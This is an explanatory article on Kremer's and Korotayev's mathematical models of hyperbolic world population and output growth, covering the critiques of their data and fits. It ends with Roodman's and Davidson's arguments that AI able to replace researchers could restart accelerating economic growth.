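# Korotayev's model of hyperbolic world growth and its use in arguments about AI

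## Hyperbolic population growth and its first explanations, 1960 to 1993

World population and output grew faster and faster for thousands of years, until about 1973. From 2005 the Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev and several co-authors published mathematical models of that acceleration. The models describe a loop in which more people make more inventions, and more inventions support more people. Others had described this loop earlier, and Korotayev's work belongs to a line of research that began with a short article on population in 1960. This research raises the questions of why world growth sped up for so long and whether artificial intelligence (AI) could make it speed up again. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied the long-run pattern for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was also asking whether AI could surpass human intelligence.

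In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer collected estimates that show how much population growth accelerated. By his estimates, it averaged less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600. In the 1960s it was 2% a year.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A population that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially. At 0.1% a year, a population of 10 million adds 10,000 people in a year, and once it reaches 100 million it adds 100,000. The mechanism is first-order positive feedback, in which a quantity grows in proportion to its own size.

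Suppose instead that the percentage growth rate also rises with population, so that a population of 100 million grows at 1% a year. It then adds a million people a year, a hundred times as many as the original 10 million did. This requires second-order positive feedback, in which two quantities speed up each other's growth and the percentage growth rate rises with size. In the models discussed here, the two quantities are population and technology.

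With N for population and t for time, the hundredfold rule is

dN/dt = N²/C,

where C is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² gives (1/N²)·dN/dt = 1/C. The left side is the speed at which 1/N falls, so 1/N falls in a straight line, by 1/C every year, and reaches zero at some date t0. Before that date 1/N equals (t0 − t)/C, which means that

N = C/(t0 − t).

This curve describes hyperbolic growth. The formula gives an infinite population at t0, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity, so the equation must stop describing the world at some point before then. Exponential growth has no such date, and its doubling time stays constant. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half of the time left until t0. A century before the singularity, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after it 25, and the one after that 12.5.

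### The forecast of 1960

In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as when fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that people are different because they communicate, so a larger population can form larger coalitions. They pictured mankind as a single player in a game against nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population N, in proportion to N^(1/k), and estimated k from historical data.

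A search of the literature gave them 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day. They removed those that seemed merely to copy others and fitted the curve by least squares:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent k was 0.990, give or take 0.009, close enough to 1 that later writers simply use the plain hyperbola. The data points deviated from the curve by about 7%. The famous date comes from the decimal in 2026.87, since 87% of the way through 2026 falls on 13 November. The authors gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. They also calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his time, could have found the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

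The forecast held only if growth continued as it had for two millennia, and the authors used it to argue against letting that happen. They wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate by about half and bring the average family to slightly more than two children. *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, a TIME news report from the same year, explained that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite and wanted to draw attention to where accelerating growth leads. Kremer presumed the date was a joke. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, take it more seriously, as a sign that a pattern many centuries old was about to end.

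The pattern did end, though population took some time to fall below the curve. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two batches of letters that *Science* printed in response in 1961 and a 1987 follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was still ahead in 1990, at 5.33 billion compared with 5.03 billion under the 1960 formula. But the growth rate had stopped rising. By the mid-1980s it was 1.8% a year, compared with about 2.4% under the formula.

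The 1960 article did not explain why the number of people added each year should grow with the square of the population rather than with some other power. Its idea of coalitions against nature was too loose to imply a square.

### Kremer's model

Kremer derived the square from two older ideas. Thomas Malthus argued in the eighteenth century that the available technology limits population. The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. According to Korotayev and Malkov, Rein Taagepera seems to have been the first to explain hyperbolic growth in a similar way, and Kremer credits Ronald Lee with a similar model from 1988.

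The model starts with production. World output G depends on technology T and population N, while the amount of land stays fixed:

G = T·N^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Because land is fixed, extra workers add less and less. If α is 2/3, twice as many workers produce only 59% more.

Next comes population. Output per person is G/N, or T·N^(α−1), and it falls as the land fills up. Kremer assumes that population grows when output per person is above a level m and shrinks when it is below. This m is subsistence output in the sense that people at that level just replace themselves; it can lie above the physical minimum. In the simple version of the model population adjusts at once, so output per person always equals m, and

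N = (T/m)^(1/(1−α)).

Better technology therefore ends up as more people living at the same standard. With α at 2/3, doubling T allows eight times the population.

The last ingredient is invention. A plough costs the same to invent whether ten people use the design or ten million, a property that economists call nonrivalry. If each person has the same chance of a useful idea, twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer also assumes that each idea improves technology by a percentage, not by a fixed amount. This gives

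(dT/dt)/T = bN,

where b is research productivity per person.

The pieces now fit together. Taking logarithms of the population equation and differentiating shows that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, in percentage terms. Substituting bN for the growth rate of technology gives (dN/dt)/N = bN/(1−α), and multiplying by N gives

dN/dt = [b/(1−α)]·N².

This is the hyperbolic equation, with C equal to (1−α)/b.

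Korotayev and Malkov illustrate the result with a population that grows from 10 million to 100 million. With ten times as many inventors, technology grows ten times as fast in percentage terms, and so does the population. Because the population is also ten times larger, it adds a hundred times as many people. They also write that technology must have grown about tenfold to feed the larger population. This is looser than Kremer's equations, which give the same hundredfold result but have technology (T) rise only by a factor of 10^(1−α), or about 2.2 if α is 2/3.

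The model applies to the world as a whole. In Kremer's example, Belgium is richer than Zaire because it makes better use of technology from around the world, and the small number of inventors in Belgium hardly matters.

The most doubtful assumption is that ideas improve technology by a constant percentage. The economist Charles Jones pointed out that this implies productivity growth should speed up as population rises, which did not happen in the decades after the Second World War. Kremer therefore also considered a general form, dT/dt = b·N^ψ·T^φ, in which ψ measures how strongly research depends on the number of people and φ how strongly it depends on existing technology. The growth rate of population is then proportional to N raised to the power ψ − (1−α)(1−φ). If each idea adds only a fixed amount to technology (φ = 0, ψ = 1) and α is 2/3, the power is 2/3 instead of 1, so growth is slower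 but still faster than exponential. Roodman, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, stressed that any power above zero leads to a singularity if the curve is projected forward. He estimates the power at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE.

Kremer's full model also explains why the acceleration stopped. Births cannot respond instantly to better technology, so population falls behind as technology improves faster. Output per person then rises gradually above m. At low incomes, this speeds up population growth further, but past a certain income families have fewer children. This is the demographic transition, after which higher income no longer increases population growth. Kremer showed that the model must reach this point eventually, but he left a numerical model of the transition to later research. He also did not turn the model into a testable account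 of world output, a gap that Korotayev's equations for surplus address.

### Kremer's two tests

Kremer first compared growth rates with population levels over 37 periods, beginning a million years ago with the toolmaking *Homo erectus*. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population, growth rates would be unrelated to population levels. He found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth per year, and that population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The fitted line passes through zero, within the margin of error, as the model requires. Its slope corresponds to a C of about 191 billion, close to the 179 billion published in 1960. Three other collections of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

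The weak point is the early data. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a one-off jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbola. Kremer had argued that random errors work against his result, because an underestimate in one period makes the growth that follows look too fast, and so links small populations to high growth. He also got nearly the same slope, 0.54, using only the data after 200 BCE. But that means the dubious early figures add little support to the result, which depends mostly on the last few centuries.

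The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to support much. He still preferred a model of continuous acceleration, because a model with three separate exponential phases needs more adjustable parameters and fits the period after 1500 badly. The regression shows that growth rose with population in the modern era, but it provides little evidence about whether the rise before then was smooth.

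Even perfect data would not show that larger populations caused faster invention. Kremer noted that the same curve would appear if population had no influence and existing technology sped up further invention strongly enough, with φ at about 4. He rejected this explanation because technology roughly doubled after the war, and with φ at 4 its growth rate should then have risen eightfold.

His second test was meant to deal with this problem directly. Around 10,000 BCE the melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world, and contact between them almost ceased. If population drives invention, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have pulled ahead by the time Columbus sailed. Kremer's figures for about 1500 are these:

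| Region | People per km² | Population | Land area (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 4.85 | 407 million | 84 million |
| Americas | 0.36 | 14 million | 38 million |
| Australia | 0.026 | 200,000 | 7.7 million |
| Tasmania | 0.018 to 0.074 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 68,000 |
| Flinders Island | none | none | under 10,000 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, the people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers, and the Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. The probability that the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

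The predicted densities fit less well in size than in order. Kremer chose the research productivity that would produce the Old World's density in 1500 and used it to calculate the other densities. The results were about right for Australia and Tasmania, but the figure for the Americas was 0.056 people per km², less than a sixth of the estimate. The calculation also required the growth rate to rise by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the slope in his first test. Kremer suggested that too low a starting population and uneven land quality might explain part of the gap, and that the simple research equation might also be wrong.

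The comparison is still the better evidence that population matters, because if technology accelerated by itself everywhere, there would be no reason for Tasmania to fall behind. But besides more inventors, a large landmass has more climates and more wild plants and animals to domesticate. Five regions are too few to separate these advantages from the effect of population.

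## Korotayev's model of technology, population and surplus, 2005 to 2012

In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts at once to whatever technology allows. Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, kept Kremer's two assumptions, that technology limits population and that more people invent more, but gave population time to catch up. His model consists of two equations:

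dN/dt = a(bK − N)N

dK/dt = cNK.

K is the level of technology, written as T in Kremer's equations above, and bK is the number of people the Earth can support at that level. If K stayed fixed, the first equation would describe the fruit flies in the milk bottle, whose numbers level off as they approach a limit. In the second equation, K grows by a percentage that rises with population, which keeps raising the limit. Once population follows closely behind the limit, both grow at a rate of about cN, so dN/dt is about cN², which is the hyperbolic equation.

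To simulate this, Korotayev counted people in tens of billions, set a and b to 1, and started each run with population at the limit. That left only c to fit, and he chose the value that minimized the squared errors. The table gives his results. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. The singularity dates are calculated from his constants.

| Period | Starting population | c | R² | Singularity |
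|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–500 BCE | 4 million | 0.32 | 0.964 | about 240 BCE |
| 500 BCE–1962 CE | 100 million | 0.041 | 0.9966 | about 2040 |
| 1650–1962 CE | 545 million | 0.051 | 0.9978 | about 2025 |

A run starting in 25,000 BCE still had an R² of 0.962. Korotayev attributed its hyperbolic shape to the last ten millennia BCE and saw no sign of hyperbolic growth between 40,000 and 10,000 BCE.

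Despite the high values of R², no single curve fits the whole period. The same equations fit the data before and after 500 BCE only if c is almost eight times as large in the earlier period, and with the earlier value population would have become infinite in the third century BCE. Korotayev took the change in c as a sign that human society was radically transformed in the first millennium BCE, when distant regions became more closely connected. But closer connections should help inventions spread and so raise c, whereas c fell. A simpler explanation is that growth rates rise less than proportionally with population, as Kremer's general form allows. A model that assumes strict proportionality then needs a smaller c when population is larger.

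### The surplus model

Nobody has measured the world's level of technology over two thousand years, so the second equation cannot be tested directly. Korotayev and Malkov therefore replaced technology with surplus (S), which is output per person above the subsistence level m. Surplus can be calculated from estimates of output and population.

They began with Kremer's production equation, G = T·N^α, and let population grow in proportion to surplus:

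dN/dt = aSN.

Suppose that technology improves by a constant percentage r every year. As in Kremer's model, output per person stays constant when population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Since population grows at the rate aS, surplus settles at

S = r/[a(1−α)].

Faster invention thus leaves a larger surplus, because population needs time to use it up. If technology stands still, surplus shrinks to zero. Now add the assumption that r is proportional to the number of people. Surplus then becomes proportional to population as well, or S = kN. In that case dS/dt is k times dN/dt, and with b written for the product ka, the model is

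dN/dt = aSN

dS/dt = bNS

G = mN + SN.

The first two lines are second-order positive feedback in its plainest form: surplus sets the percentage growth rate of population, and population sets that of surplus. Putting kN in place of S in the first equation gives dN/dt = akN², so population again follows N = C/(t0 − t), with C equal to 1/(ak). Surplus per person follows the same curve, multiplied by k. Total surplus output is the product of the two:

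SN = kC²/(t0 − t)².

In the model, surplus output follows quadratic-hyperbolic growth. Surplus output and population both have their singularity at t0, but when the time left until t0 halves, population doubles and surplus output quadruples.

The model makes the surprising prediction that surplus per person is proportional to population. Korotayev and Malkov tested this on the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of output in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices between countries. The relationship had an R² of 0.98 from the year 1 to 2002, and above 0.996 from 1820 to 1958. They also compared yearly increases and found that each additional dollar of surplus per person went with about 1.04 million additional people. This makes b equal to 0.96a, which leaves one constant to fit.

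### How well the curves fit

Korotayev and Malkov fitted simple and quadratic hyperbolas to Maddison's figures for the years 1 to 1973. Although they call this period Malthusian, it includes the whole Industrial Revolution and the post-war boom. Their best curve for output had its singularity on 23 July 2005, which they jokingly called an economic doomsday. With dates rounded to whole years, their formulas give the following values:

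| Curve | Formula | R² | Year 1 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, quadratic (billions of dollars) | 17,749,573/(2006 − t)² | 0.9986 | 4.4 | 16,300 |
| Output, simple (billions of dollars) | 227,906/(1987 − t) | 0.9956 | 115 | 16,300 |
| Population, simple (millions) | 163,159/(2014 − t) | 0.9991 | 81 | 3,980 |
| Population, quadratic (millions) | 33,505,221/(2065 − t)² | 0.9963 | 8 | 3,960 |

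For the year 1, Maddison estimated output at $102.5 billion and population at 231 million. The preferred curves are therefore too low by a factor of 23 for output and almost three for population. The simple hyperbola for output has a lower R² but comes within 12% of Maddison's figure.

R² can be so high because it compares squared errors with the squared spread of the data. The preferred output curve is off by $98 billion in the year 1, which is 0.6% of output in 1973 and negligible once squared. A curve that matches the nineteenth and twentieth centuries will have an R² above 0.99 whatever values it gives for antiquity.

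The model explains the miss, because only surplus output, SN, should follow a quadratic hyperbola, and there was hardly any in the year 1. Korotayev and Malkov set subsistence output per person, m, at $440, so total subsistence output, mN, came to $101.6 billion and surplus output to about $1 billion. Surplus output overtakes subsistence output only when output per person passes $880. Until then, total output grows roughly in proportion to population, and a quadratic hyperbola describes only the smaller part of it.

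Graber (2008), in *Review of Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov, and Daria Khaltourina*, raised a further problem with the same authors' 2006 books. Population in one year depends heavily on population the year before, so the data points are not independent, and regressions on such series exaggerate both R² and statistical significance. He noticed long runs of points on the same side of the fitted curves, a typical symptom of this dependence. He also wanted a systematic comparison with rival curves. Korotayev had reported that the hyperbolic model beat an exponential one, a weak rival, for 10,000 to 500 BCE.

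### An exact solution

Korotayev and Malkov also ran the two equations forward in yearly steps from AD 1. They started with 230.82 million people and a surplus of $4.225, set a at 0.000011383, and reported an R² of 0.9986 for output.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves dS/dN = 0.96, so

S − S0 = 0.96(N − N0).

With their starting values this becomes S = 0.96(N − 226.4), with N in millions. Substituting it into the population equation gives

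dN/dt = 0.96a·N(N − 226.4).

The solution reaches infinity after ln[N0/(N0 − 226.4)]/(0.96a × 226.4) years. The logarithm is about 3.96 and the denominator about 0.00247, which gives 1,600 years. With the published constant, the singularity therefore falls in about 1601, and the simulated population passes the 1973 level around 1580. The simulation's annual steps delay this by only about five years.

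The published graph runs smoothly to 1973, so it must come from a different constant or different starting values. If a is about 0.0000091, the singularity moves to 2003, and the model gives 3.9 billion people and an output of $15.8 trillion in 1973, close to the fitted curves. A slightly smaller value of a would put the singularity in 2006. Korotayev later restated the model in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* with a and b as unspecified parameters, which leaves the discrepancy unresolved.

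A misprint in the constant would be harmless, but the simulation also starts far from the balanced path, on which surplus is proportional to population. The hyperbola depends on that proportionality, and Korotayev and Malkov state in a footnote that their simplified equations apply only on the balanced path. On that path, surplus in the year 1 would have been 0.96 × 231, or about $222 per person, instead of $4. Even with the corrected constant, the model gives about 450 million people for 1650, compared with the 545 million that Korotayev used in 2005. When the model is run backwards, population never falls below 226 million, so the model cannot describe how population grew to that size.

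The starting surplus is also very uncertain. Maddison's figures imply an output of $444 per person in the year 1, and he put subsistence at $400. Korotayev and Malkov added 10% to the subsistence figure for the roads, officials and armies that a complex society needs to maintain itself. Without that addition, the initial surplus would be about ten times as large.

### Was there one world to model?

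The equations treat humanity as a single population in which everyone can use every invention. But before 1492 nothing that happened in western Eurasia could affect Tasmania. Korotayev wrote that he was strongly suspicious of such models at first, and he illustrated the objection with a world whose population quadruples but lives in four regions without any contact. Together the regions make four times as many inventions, but each has only its own, so technology grows no faster than before.

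Korotayev's answer is the World System, his name for the connected societies among which major inventions spread. Other scholars, following the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, count societies as one system only if they trade bulk goods. By that standard China and Rome were separate, because they exchanged only luxuries. Korotayev argued that the movement of knowledge is enough when the subject is the spread of technology. Ironworking, for example, spread from the Atlantic to the Pacific within a few centuries in the first millennium BCE. By the first century CE, the connected belt from the Mediterranean to East Asia covered less than half of the land but held more than 90% of all people. Isolated societies such as Tasmania, with its few thousand people, had almost no effect on the world total.

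He later narrowed the criterion from information to usable innovations. For example, Japanese ships sometimes drifted to America, and their crews could have described horses to people there, but the description would have been useless without any horses.

This answers the objection well for the past two thousand years, but less convincingly for earlier periods. For those, Korotayev relied partly on the growth pattern itself, arguing that since population grew hyperbolically between the tenth and first millennia BCE, most people must already have belonged to one system. But the model's fit to that growth cannot be evidence that people were connected if their connection is needed to justify the model. He does have independent evidence, such as the spread of wheat, barley and cattle from the Middle East to East Asia in the third millennium BCE. By his own account, however, major innovations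 took centuries to spread at that time. Graber found it awkward to rely on such slow diffusion when the equations assume that all inventors continuously draw on one stock of technology.

### Was population at its limit?

In *Interpretations of Hyperbolic Growth*, Nielsen (2016) accepted that population grew hyperbolically but rejected the loop as an explanation. He argued that nobody has shown that population stayed close to the Earth's carrying capacity for thousands of years, and that it was probably far below it, since so few people lived on such a large planet. In his view, people multiply because they have children, and they do so quickly in poor countries with little technology. He also called the loop circular, since it explains population by technology and technology by population.

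The charge that the model is circular is mistaken. Each equation describes a separate effect, either of which could be absent, and together with starting values the equations determine a definite path. Fast population growth in poor countries doesn't count against the model either, because Korotayev attributes it to falling death rates caused by innovations from richer countries.

Nielsen's point about the limit is stronger. Korotayev argued that foragers could never have numbered more than about 10 million, because wild food is limited, so later growth required farming and then more intensive farming. This shows that technology mattered over the long run, but not that population was near its limit in any particular century. In the 2005 simulations, Korotayev set the limit equal to the starting population instead of measuring it. The surplus model improves on this because it needs no fixed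 limit, only a growth rate that rises with income, which can be checked wherever reliable income data exist.

### How good are the ancient data?

Such data do not exist for most of the period. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) examined Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History* and concluded that most of its figures for countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. The atlas gives 35% of countries the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for the year 1 partly on the grounds that it fitted a smoothly rising curve better.

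Korotayev used the atlas directly for the period before 500 BCE, and indirectly, through Maddison, after that. Maddison relied on it extensively for the years before 1500, and changed only 23% of its country figures for the year 1000. A smooth curve through these numbers therefore partly reflects how McEvedy and Jones imagined the past. Errors in the early figures hardly affect the reported R² for 1 to 1973, because those figures contribute so little to it.

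In better modern data series, growth appears to have a different shape, but the difficulty remains. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plotted 1/N against time, which gives a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. He found roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, then a slow acceleration that would have reached a singularity only in 3130. Around 1700 growth became about four times as fast, and from then until 2000 the data follow a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030. He attributed the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

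Yakovenko derived his curves from Korotayev and Malkov's pair of equations, replacing surplus with a general "fitness" of civilisation. As in the exact solution above, population and fitness then differ by a constant. If the constant is positive, a small population grows exponentially and a large one hyperbolically. If it is negative, a population below a certain threshold shrinks. Yakovenko rejected this case because it does not match world population. Korotayev and Malkov's starting values imply a negative constant, with the threshold at 226 million people.

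The break he places around 1700 is uncertain too, because his data before 1800 come from a database that also draws on McEvedy and Jones. Still, the hyperbola is well supported only for the last three centuries, and researchers dispute whether growth in that period continued an older acceleration or began a new one.

### How the loop ended

The loop works only if higher income raises population growth, and for most of the period it did. In Maddison's data for the years 1 to 1973, surplus per person and the growth rate of world population have a correlation of 0.961. Korotayev and Malkov attribute this to falling death rates. As output per person rises from $440 towards $3,500, people eat better and have better sanitation and medicine. Among countries in this range in 1960, the correlation between income and the death rate was −0.634. Birth rates do not fall at first and may rise, partly because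 more women survive through their childbearing years.

Above about $3,500 the death rate has little further to fall. Birth rates then drop as more women go to school, family planning becomes available and social security replaces children as support in old age. In the world figures, this demographic transition appears as a reversal:

| Surplus per person | Correlation with population growth |
|---|---|
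| All values, 1–1973 | 0.961 |
| $2,400–3,500 | −0.028 |
| Above $4,800 | −0.995 |

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on the nine years from 1994 to 2002, when income was rising and population growth was falling, and any two steady trends would correlate almost perfectly. Comparisons between countries are better evidence. Among countries with incomes above roughly $3,000 to $3,500 per person, the richer ones had slower population growth in both 1975 and 2001.

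A fuller model that includes this reversal dates from the same year as the first one. Korotaev, Malkov and Khalturina (2005), in *Mathematical model of world population, economics, technology and education grouth* (the names are a different transliteration), described a system of three equations that added education. Postnikov (2015), in *Analytical properties of a three-compartmental dynamical demographic model*, gives the version from their 2006 book, where L is the literate share of the population:

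dN/dt = aNS(1 − L)

dS/dt = bNS

dL/dt = cSL(1 − L).

When almost nobody can read, 1 − L is close to 1 and the surplus model applies unchanged. As literacy spreads, less of the surplus turns into population growth, and when everyone can read, population stops growing. Surplus also funds schools, so the growth that drives the hyperbola eventually ends it by spreading literacy. Korotayev and his co-authors divided the third equation by the first, which shows that L is proportional to N^(c/a). The final population therefore depends only on the ratio a/c and on how many people there were at a given level of literacy. With the ratio of 1.32 from the 2006 book, population ends up at 2.5 times its size when half the world could read. Postnikov later wrote surplus as a function of population too, which reduces the system to a single equation.

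The surplus equation has nothing similar to slow growth. Once N is constant, surplus per person grows exponentially at the rate bN. If b keeps the value that fits the two-equation model, surplus would grow at about 7% a year in a world of 8 billion people, far faster than the world economy has grown. Literacy can explain why population growth stopped accelerating, but not why income growth didn't speed up as the number of possible inventors doubled. Jones had raised the same objection to Kremer's assumption about ideas.

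## The argument that AI could restart the loop, 2019 to 2021

After the demographic transition, extra output no longer brought extra people, and so it no longer brought extra inventors. Machines had taken over much of the physical work, but as the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), "tractors can't invent things". His essay, which grew out of a conversation with Christiano, was an early popular statement of the argument that AI could restart the loop. The argument runs as follows:

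1. For most of history, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and ideas raised output.
2. The demographic transition cut the link from output to people.
3. AI systems that can do the work of researchers would restore the link, because people can spend extra output on building more of them.

Alexander described this as a way to convert money into researchers. In the past, more wealth meant more food and more children, and so more researchers. Sending more people to college is a poor substitute. The AI would not have to be much smarter than a human, as long as more money bought more computing power for research, but it would have to replace researchers. When a reader suggested that AI would first make human scientists more productive, Alexander agreed but doubted that this was enough, since a second AI assistant would not help a scientist as much as the first.

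Alexander credited the whole loop to von Foerster, although the explanation based on technology came from later authors such as Kremer. He also passed on Christiano's theory that incomes began to rise in England around 1650 because technology had started to improve faster than people could multiply. That biological limit does not apply to machines. A loop that ran through factories could also have a much shorter generation time (the time it takes to go round once), since a child needs about two decades to become an inventor.

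### The condition for hyperbolic growth

Whether the restored loop would accelerate depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Kremer's general research equation, with λ for the exponent written ψ above, is

dT/dt = cN^λ·T^φ.

If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last. Now let population follow technology as in Kremer's simple model, so that N is proportional to T^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the research equation makes dT/dt proportional to T^p, where

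p = φ + λ/(1−α).

The percentage growth rate of technology is then proportional to T^(p−1). If p exceeds 1, growth speeds up as technology improves and reaches a singularity, as in hyperbolic growth. If p equals 1, growth is exponential, and if p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Published values of φ fall on both sides of this threshold. Roodman cites two in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind his essay. Charles Jones used a φ of 0.5 to simulate history since 25,000 BCE. With α at 2/3 and λ at 1, p is 3.5, and each doubling of technology takes less than a fifth as long as the previous one. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues later studied how much research American productivity growth has required since 1930, and their estimate corresponds to a φ of −2.1. That makes p 0.9, so each doubling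 takes 7% longer than the last, even though population still rises with output.

Suppose next that N stops responding to output. If N is constant and φ is below 1, technology keeps improving but at a falling percentage rate. If the number of researchers grows by n per year for some other reason, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/(1−φ). With φ at −2.1, the number of researchers must grow by 3.1% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year. Economists call such models semi-endogenous. They explain why income growth did not speed up as the number of possible inventors doubled. The additional researchers only offset the growing difficulty of research.

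To move from people to machines, let N count AI workers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, treats them like other capital. Their owners invest a share s of output in new ones each year, and a share δ of the existing ones wears out:

dN/dt = sG − δN.

With technology fixed, the number of AI workers settles where output per worker, G/N, equals δ/s. The ratio δ/s replaces subsistence output m, and N is again proportional to T^(1/(1−α)).

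The value of α may be much higher in a modern economy than in a farming economy, where the fixed supply of land holds it down. Roodman's illustrative modern economy gives natural resources a weight of only 0.1 and everything else except technology a weight of 0.9. If people can build all of the rest, α is 0.9 and 1/(1−α) is 10. Roodman also recalculated the estimate by Bloom and his colleagues, measuring research by its cost in output, and got −3.0. With α at 0.9, this makes p equal to 7, far above the threshold. Growth could therefore accelerate in an economy of machines even if research were too difficult for growth to accelerate with a farming population. But this requires AI to replace labour throughout production and research, and the inputs that nobody can build to remain unimportant.

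### Roodman's model

Roodman's main model leaves out these separate inputs and projects what would happen if the past pattern of growth continued. He assembled a series for gross world product, the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year. In 1990 dollars, the series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early population figures come from McEvedy and Jones, so the doubts about their atlas apply here too.

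Roodman cites Korotayev among those who had already fitted hyperbolic curves, and complains that such papers typically describe their methods imprecisely and give no standard errors. He took his own model from Lee and Kremer. Davidson also relies on Lee, Kremer and Roodman for his historical models.

In simplified form, Roodman's equation is

growth rate of G = sG^B + δ + random shock,

where s and δ are constants that he estimated from the data. If B is above zero, growth tends to rise with the size of the economy. Most earlier authors fitted a smooth curve and treated the deviations from it as errors. In Roodman's model, a shock changes the size of the economy and therefore all later growth, so an epidemic could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. In one of his first twenty simulated histories, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it has not done so by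 5000 CE.

He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Starting from 2019, however, the fitted model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. The median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The date depends on the data he used:

| Data | B | Median singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
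| Output since 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Roodman also raised and lowered the early output figures, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, and the date moved only to 2043 or 2050. He shifted all the early figures in the same direction each time, so the test does not show what would happen if their smooth rise were invented.

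Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to data from before a given year and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, so growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the earlier pattern implied. All four figures since 1990 were low compared with the predictions. Without shocks or depreciation, the curve grows at a rate of 1/[B(t0 − t)], or about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. The forecast for 2047 therefore starts from a growth rate well above the real one.

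Roodman did not take the prediction of infinite output literally, because new techniques need time to spread, people change how much they invest, and natural resources are limited. When he extended a model with several inputs to include resources that economic activity depletes, output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concluded that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could spike or plunge. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, if one came.

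### Davidson's report

Davidson asked how likely explosive growth, meaning growth of gross world product above 30% a year, is by 2100. He reported that Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of reaching that rate by 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. But he did not adopt this forecast, because the model makes sense only if more output still leads to more people.

His explanation rests on accumulable inputs, the factors of production that people can increase by reinvesting output. In an example from Roodman's essay, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy then adds four units of each input instead of one. Each input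 rises from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36.

In the past, labour, capital and technology could all be accumulated. From about 1880, richer families in the leading economies had fewer children, and labour was no longer part of the loop. According to Davidson, reinvestment in capital and technology alone was too weak to overcome the growing difficulty of research. He therefore does not regard steady growth since then as evidence against the older loop. The timing supports him, since income growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating around 1900, after their own demographic transition, and growth in world output stopped accelerating around 1960, shortly before world population growth peaked.

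Davidson considered the rival explanation that research became much harder in the twentieth century, and concluded that growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to respond to output. But this conclusion depends on what else can accumulate. In the calculation with α at 2/3 and φ at −2.1, a responsive population was not enough to keep growth accelerating, but it becomes enough if capital also accumulates and land matters little.

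AI that could do any human job would let extra output produce extra labour again. Davidson reached the same result from models designed for growth since 1900, without ancient data. In those models, extra capital eventually stops helping, just as extra laptops don't help when nobody is left to use them. If AI can replace the users, this limit disappears, and many of the models then produce explosive growth.

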